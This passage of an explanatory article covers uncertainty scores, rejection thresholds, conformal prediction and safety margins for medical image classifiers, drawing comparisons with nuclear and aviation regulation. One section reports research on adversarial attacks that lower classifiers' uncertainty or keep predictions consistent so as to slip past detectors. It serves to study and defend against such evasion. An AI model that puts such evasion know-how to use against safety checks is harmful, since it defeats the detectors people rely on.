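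An attacker can also undermine the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not been trained on. Discarding uncertain predictions worked well at first, with a score of 78% for dropout. When they slightly altered the house numbers to lower the networks' uncertainty about them, the score fell to 15%, so the system was rejecting mostly the familiar images. All these experiments used predictive entropy because the researchers had found no advantage in mutual information.

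### Why a detection rate is not a failure rate

Nuclear risk analysts can use past failures to predict future ones because a pump doesn't respond to their predictions. In the NRC data, pumps that supply plants with cooling water failed twice in about 16.3 million hours of operation, or about once every 930 years. That rate doesn't predict sabotage. A saboteur chooses the moment and can disable the backup pump as well, so it would be wrong to multiply the two pumps' small failure probabilities. The NRC lecture therefore puts sabotage under completeness uncertainty.

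The same caution applies to the 75% detection rate that Carlini and Wagner measured, which covers only one kind of attack by people who ignored the detector. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Even at a detection rate of 96%, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure does not make independent attempts, so the chance of success could be higher.

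### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have found the same reversed ranking as in the cats-and-dogs test, so the coding errors there probably don't explain it. Kalita and Singh (2026) attacked 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*. They treated low softmax confidence as the warning and measured how well it separated attacked images from clean ones. Stronger attacks made the classifiers more confident, so the AUROC fell from 0.370 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2 steps out of 255 to 0.105 at 4 steps and 0.023 at 8.

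The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from the training data rose from 0.723 to 0.875 over the same range, which supports the off-manifold hypothesis. But Carlini and Wagner found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where a density score rated 80% of attacked images as *more* typical of the training data than the originals. They looked for the smallest alteration that worked, whereas Kalita and Singh's attacks raised the classifier's confidence as far as the limit allowed. The hypothesis may therefore hold for some attacks but not for those that change an image very little, as Li and Gal had warned.

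Kalita and Singh were mainly interested in a consistency score. To compute it, they change the image slightly in six ways, such as by rotating or blurring it, and check whether the prediction stays the same. Dropout is a similar test that changes the network instead of the image. Against attackers who ignored the score, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83. Against those who put the most effort into keeping predictions stable, the AUROC fell to 0.09 at 4 steps and 0.05 at 8, but only 6% of these attacks at 4 steps and 9% at 8 still changed the label.

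Kalita and Singh infer that an attacker can rarely fool the classifier and keep its predictions stable at the same time. Their intermediate case is less reassuring, because attackers who put less weight on stability changed the label in 70% of cases at 4 steps and 86% at 8, and the detector's AUROC was 0.67.

The same experiment shows that a rule against unusually high confidence would be fragile. At 4 steps, the rule's AUROC for separating wrong from right predictions on attacked images would have been 0.90 for the plain attack, 0.77 for the intermediate one and 0.50 (chance level) for the most evasive one, even though the attackers were trying to evade a different score.

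Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that attacks on CLIP, a large pretrained model, also often reduced its predictive uncertainty along with its accuracy. They retrained CLIP's image encoder on attacked images so that its uncertainty would rise under attack.

Two papers report the opposite for dropout. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), uncertainty rose when attacks caused a misclassification, but the evidence is a few example images. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports a sharp rise on attacked photographs of faces and calls it a reliable signal. Both used standard attacks that did not account for the uncertainty score. Carlini and Wagner's dropout detector had also done well under those conditions.

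Testing inputs in batches may reveal an attack that is too faint to detect in a single image. *USAD* (2026) tests for changes in the uncertainty of a batch. With batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images and very small alterations, one of its tests detected between 26% and 79% of attacks, depending on the type of attack. Larger batches help only if the attack changes the measured uncertainty. A hospital using such a test would also learn only that something was wrong with a batch of scans, not which scan to check.

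Adversarial training changes the network itself by adding attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had an uncertainty score that ranked mistakes above correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.87 on clean images and 0.78 under a standard attack. The score therefore remained useful, at least against that attack, but the network still mislabelled 46% of the attacked images. Its accuracy on clean images was 85%, compared with 93% to 95% for the ordinarily trained networks in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

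## Turning a score into a decision not to trust a prediction

The score at which a hospital should send a scan to a radiologist depends on how often the classifier is wrong, and on how much harm a mistake does compared with taking up the radiologist's time. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Two hospitals with the same classifier could therefore have good reasons to use different scores if, for example, one has fewer radiologists.

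### Accepting or refusing one prediction

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, and that refusing the label and having a person read the scan correctly costs $r$. If the averaged probability of the chosen label is 90%, the estimated chance of error is 10%, so accepting it has an expected cost of 0.1. Refusing is at least as cheap when

$$\max_c \bar p_c \le 1 - r$$

This is Chow's rule, from 1970, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states for any number of classes. If refusing costs 0.2, the hospital should accept any label with a probability above 80%. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the probability is 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

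The rule uses only the averaged probabilities. Each network implies its own chance of error, and the average of these chances is one minus the averaged probability of the predicted class, however much the networks disagree. A scan that every network puts at 50% has the same estimated chance of error as one that half the networks put at 99% and half at 1%, so mutual information adds nothing to this decision.

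The same is true if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed tumour, 5 to a false alarm and 1 to a radiologist's reading. Accepting "no tumour" is then worthwhile only if the averaged probability of a tumour is below 1%, and accepting "tumour" only if it is above 80%. Predictive entropy can't reproduce this rule. It is the same for a 10% and a 90% chance of a tumour, but the hospital should refuse the first prediction and accept the second.

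*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the class probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. Disagreement between networks can help correct the averaged probabilities before the hospital applies the rule. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out data, so it makes every prediction more confident or every prediction less confident. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) adds a second constant, which multiplies each network's distance from the ensemble's average raw score.

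For example, suppose two networks' raw scores for "tumour" exceed those for "no tumour" by 3 and 1 on one scan and by 2.05 and 1.95 on another. The averaged probabilities of a tumour are 84% and 88%, so a hospital with a refusal cost of 0.2 accepts both labels. If the second constant, which multiplies the disagreement, is 4, the probabilities become 56% and 88%, and the hospital refuses the first label, on which the networks disagreed more. In tests on text classification, Heiss and colleagues' method reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15% compared with established corrections. But both constants come from familiar data, and the second has no effect when the networks agree exactly.

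### When the possible responses differ

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty matters more when the hospital can respond in several ways. Heiss and colleagues compare aleatory uncertainty to several doctors who all say they can't make a diagnosis, and epistemic uncertainty to several doctors who contradict one another.

The table gives expected costs for two scans, each with an averaged prediction of 50%. In this invented case, a wrong diagnosis costs 100, a radiologist 5 and a biopsy 20. The biopsy is always right. The radiologist is right 98% of the time about the scan that is merely unfamiliar to the networks, but can only guess about the ambiguous one. In the last row, the hospital takes biopsies to label 200 similar scans, retrains the networks, and spreads the cost over the next 1,000 scans of that kind. Retraining lowers the error rate to 2% for the unfamiliar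 kind and leaves it at 50% for the ambiguous kind.

| Response | Ambiguous scan (all networks at 50%) | Unfamiliar scan (half at 99%, half at 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the label | 50 | 50 |
| Call a radiologist | 55 | 7 |
| Take a biopsy | 20 | 20 |
| Collect data and retrain (cost per future scan) | 54 | 6 |

A hospital that sees equal numbers of the two kinds and can't tell them apart does best to take a biopsy every time, at a cost of 20 per patient. If mutual information separated them perfectly, the average cost would fall to 13.5.

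The separation doesn't have to be perfect. Calling a radiologist for scans with high mutual information is cheaper than a biopsy if a radiologist can settle at least 73% of those scans. Mistakes in the other direction are less serious. If every network misses the edge that distinguishes a tumour from a scar, the scan looks ambiguous, and the patient has a biopsy when a radiologist would have been enough.

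Deciding whether to collect more data also requires a forecast, because the new data can help only with later scans. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that, for practical purposes, one should estimate the benefit of a specific, finite amount of data. The hospital needs to know how much 200 labels would help, and that depends on which scans it labels and how it retrains the networks.

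### Setting the threshold

Suppose the hospital only wants to accept or refuse labels, and all wrong labels are equally harmful, so it scores each scan by one minus the highest averaged probability. To choose a threshold, it should run the classifier on held-out scans with known diagnoses, sort them by score, and count the errors that would remain at each possible threshold. It shouldn't simply take the threshold from Chow's rule, because the probabilities may be inaccurate.

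For each threshold, the hospital records coverage, which is the share of scans it accepts, and the error rate among those scans. In an invented example with 10,000 held-out scans, the error rate might be 5% if the hospital accepts every scan, 1% if it refuses the 20% with the highest scores, and 0.4% if it refuses 40%. The hospital chooses a threshold that gives a tolerable error rate and refuses no more scans than its staff can read. It then needs to check that threshold on a fresh set of scans, because the threshold that looks best on one set usually does so partly by luck.

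A common shortcut, which Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call "reject-or-classify", sets the threshold for an epistemic score at the 95th percentile of the held-out scores. This fixes the workload, since the hospital refuses about 5% of familiar scans, but it gives no information about the error rate among the rest. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also object that the decision depends only on the epistemic score. The system may refuse an unusual image that is easy to classify, and it always accepts or refuses with total confidence.

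Their alternative adds "refuse" as an extra class. They relabel the 5% of held-out images with the highest epistemic scores as "refuse" and use them to learn a function that converts the epistemic score into a raw score for that class. Softmax then converts the raw scores for all the classes into probabilities, so the probability of "refuse" also depends on the scores for the ordinary classes. Suppose two images both get a raw score of 5 for "refuse". If the first image's raw scores for the ordinary classes are 10 and 0, its probability of "refuse" is below 1%. If the second image's are 4.6 and 0, its probability of "refuse" is 60%.

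This method did better than reject-or-classify on several ImageNet benchmarks. However, it learns when to refuse only from the oddest of the familiar images. A large raw score can also override the epistemic warning, which is risky if the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image.

### Most alarms can be false

A detector that catches most errors and flags few correct predictions can still produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of 10,000 scans, and the threshold flags 80% of the mislabelled scans and 10% of the others. It flags 80 of the 100 mislabelled scans and 990 of the 9,900 correctly labelled ones, so only 80 of the 1,070 flagged scans, or about 7.5%, are mislabelled.

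The alarm may still be worth having. Only 20 mistakes remain among the 8,930 accepted scans, which lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.22%. The radiologist reads about 13 flagged scans for each mistake found. Whether that is a good use of time depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis would do. A radiologist who has seen a dozen false alarms in a row may also look less carefully at the next flagged scan.

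These figures change with the mix of scans. If the new machine raised the share of mislabelled scans to 10% and the detector's two rates stayed the same, 47% of flags would be correct. The alarm would look much more reliable to the radiologist, but the error rate among accepted scans would rise to 2.4%, almost eleven times what it was. The detector's own rates would probably change too.

### Testing the accepted predictions

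The argument behind the nuclear engineers' 59 runs also works for a classifier. If the error rate among accepted scans were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ randomly chosen accepted scans would be at most $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at 299 scans:

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

If the hospital checks 299 accepted scans and finds no mistake, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. It has to choose the number of scans and the threshold beforehand, since trying thresholds until one passes would invalidate the test. If it wants to allow one mistake, it needs 473 scans for the same confidence and error rate. To show an error rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 scans without a mistake.

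A good classifier can easily fail the test. With the error rate of 0.22% from the example above, it would classify all 299 scans correctly only about half the time. The hospital also needs a reliable diagnosis for every scan in the test, including those nobody would normally check.

The result applies only to scans drawn in the same way as the test scans. The classifier could pass the test easily on scans from the old machines and still mislabel one in ten from the new machine. The result also gives no assurance against an attacker, who would pick the rare inputs that the test was unlikely to include.

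The hospital therefore has to keep monitoring the system while using it. The simplest check is to count flags. With the rates above, 1,000 scans should produce about 107 flags, give or take 10, so 140 would be a clear sign of change. But if all the networks agree confidently on the unfamiliar scans, the number of flags may stay level or fall.

A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the score. The hospital could send a few randomly chosen accepted scans from each machine to a radiologist. If 10% of the accepted labels from the new machine were wrong, checking 29 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Drouin and colleagues recommend similar monitoring, feedback and corrective action for completeness uncertainty in nuclear plants.

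### Adding a margin

A nuclear plant's temperature margin can absorb some effects that the computer program leaves out. It is less obvious what a margin would be for a classifier, since a diagnosis is either right or wrong.

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains why engineers want margins even when they can calculate probabilities. Bridge designers may apply a safety factor of 2, so that by their calculation the bridge can carry twice the heaviest load they expect. This margin allows for heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, which engineers can often describe with probabilities. It also allows for imperfect theories, unknown ways of failing and human error. Hansson doubts that anyone could accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong.

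*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 safety principles into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, "safe fail" and procedural safeguards. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies these categories to classifiers. Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk of harm and the epistemic uncertainty about it, and argues that ordinary training addresses only the risk, because it minimises the average error on data that may not resemble what the system will receive in use.

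Varshney's version of a safety reserve is a worst-case comparison. Let $\theta$ stand for an unknown condition, such as the contrast of the next scanner. $R(h,\theta)$ is the expected loss of classifier $h$ under that condition, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the loss of the best classifier one could have built by knowing the condition in advance. The developer then looks for the classifier that minimises

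$$\max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

Suppose the best possible error rates are 1% at normal contrast and 4% at low contrast. A classifier with error rates of 1% and 12% has a worst gap of 8 percentage points. One with rates of 2% and 5% has a worst gap of 1 point, so the developer should prefer it, even though it makes twice as many mistakes on normal-contrast scans. Choosing by worst gap resembles a nuclear bounding analysis and has the same weakness, since it protects only against conditions that somebody thought to include.

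**A stricter threshold** is the easiest margin to add. It reduces errors that raise the score but does little about confident mistakes that the networks share. If all five networks assign 99% probability to a wrong label, a threshold strict enough to refuse it would also refuse every correct label to which they all assign 99%.

Varshney counts refusing to give a prediction as a form of safe fail, like an electrical fuse, but warns against relying on the usual trigger, low confidence. Classifiers are typically least confident near the boundary between two classes. Where there are few training data, the position of that boundary depends mostly on the network's built-in assumptions, so an input's distance from it is a poor guide to whether the prediction can be trusted. Varshney would send any input with a rare combination of features to a person, however confident the classifier is. Varshney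 and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that this works only if there is time for a person to step in. A system that acts within milliseconds needs a way to stop safely by itself, like the dead man's switch on a train.

**Conformal prediction** gives a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set includes the true label. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples, whatever the shape of the distribution. To get 95% coverage (here, the share of sets that contain the true label), the hospital could take 99 held-out scans and, for each, subtract the classifier's probability for the true diagnosis from one. It then sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the 95th. If that number is 0.7, the set for a new scan includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. A 99/1 prediction gives one diagnosis,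 which the hospital accepts, and a 60/40 prediction gives both, so a radiologist reads the scan.

This works because a new scan from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The reasoning resembles that behind the 59 runs, but the guarantee is weaker. Nineteen held-out cases are enough for 95% coverage on average over all possible sets of 19. With 59 cases, one can be 95% confident that the particular set in use gives at least 95% coverage.

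The guarantee also limits the error rate over all scans, while the hospital cares about the error rate among those it accepts. A set that contains both diagnoses can't be wrong, so every error falls on the scans with a single label. If 600 of 1,000 scans get both labels, the other 400 could include 50 errors without breaking the guarantee, and one in eight accepted labels would be wrong. According to Heiss and colleagues, conformal methods also don't balance the two kinds of uncertainty, so a system can be overconfident about some inputs and underconfident about others while looking right on average. Since the guarantee assumes that new scans come from the same source as the held-out ones, it doesn't protect against what the model omits.

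The hospital could **limit the operating domain** by allowing the classifier to read scans only from the two makes of machine in its training data. A program can read the make from the image file, so this rule would stop every scan from the third machine, including those on which all the networks agree. It needs no estimate of uncertainty, and nobody has to know why the networks would misread the new machine's scans. But it works only for differences that somebody can specify and check. The rule wouldn't catch a faulty detector in one of the old machines or a disease missing from the training data.

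**An independent backup** is the broadest protection, because it can work even when nobody has foreseen the problem. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, with disastrous results. The argument is persuasive for lifeboats, but it isn't enough to determine how much to spend on this kind of protection. A hospital that had a radiologist read every scan, for example, would save little by using a classifier.

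The backup also has to fail for different reasons than the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 100 tumours and radiologists miss 5% of tumours overall. If the failures are independent, radiologists will miss about five of those 100. If those tumours are also hard for people to see, the number might be 40. A second network trained on the same scans would probably miss even more, because the same flaws in the data could affect both networks, just as one batch of bad fuel can stop both emergency generators.

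People may also take less care when they know there is a safeguard. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. A doctor who trusts the alarm might likewise check unflagged scans less carefully, and so miss more of the errors it fails to flag.

### What regulators ask for

European aviation regulators have begun to turn some of these ideas into requirements. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within a "declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

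According to the paper, a tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such checks, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't prescribe an uncertainty score or a detection rate.

EASA is developing more detailed rules. In November 2025, it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and in June 2026 it opened a further guidance paper to ten weeks of consultation. Developers may find the operating domain the hardest part. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on translating assumptions about a whole system into requirements for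 its neural networks.

Nuclear regulators are at an earlier stage with AI, despite their long experience with uncertainty. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though some areas might need more guidance. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the guides were generally insufficient for evaluating computations that use AI, a gap that directly affects warning scores. According to slides by NRC staff, both applicants and evaluators have difficulty assessing completeness without AI guidance. An international project under the OECD's nuclear agency lists "uncertainty standards" and "AI safety envelopes" as topics to consider, according to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. Its participants concluded that being able to explain an AI system's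 output is not sufficient by itself where the safety consequences are higher.
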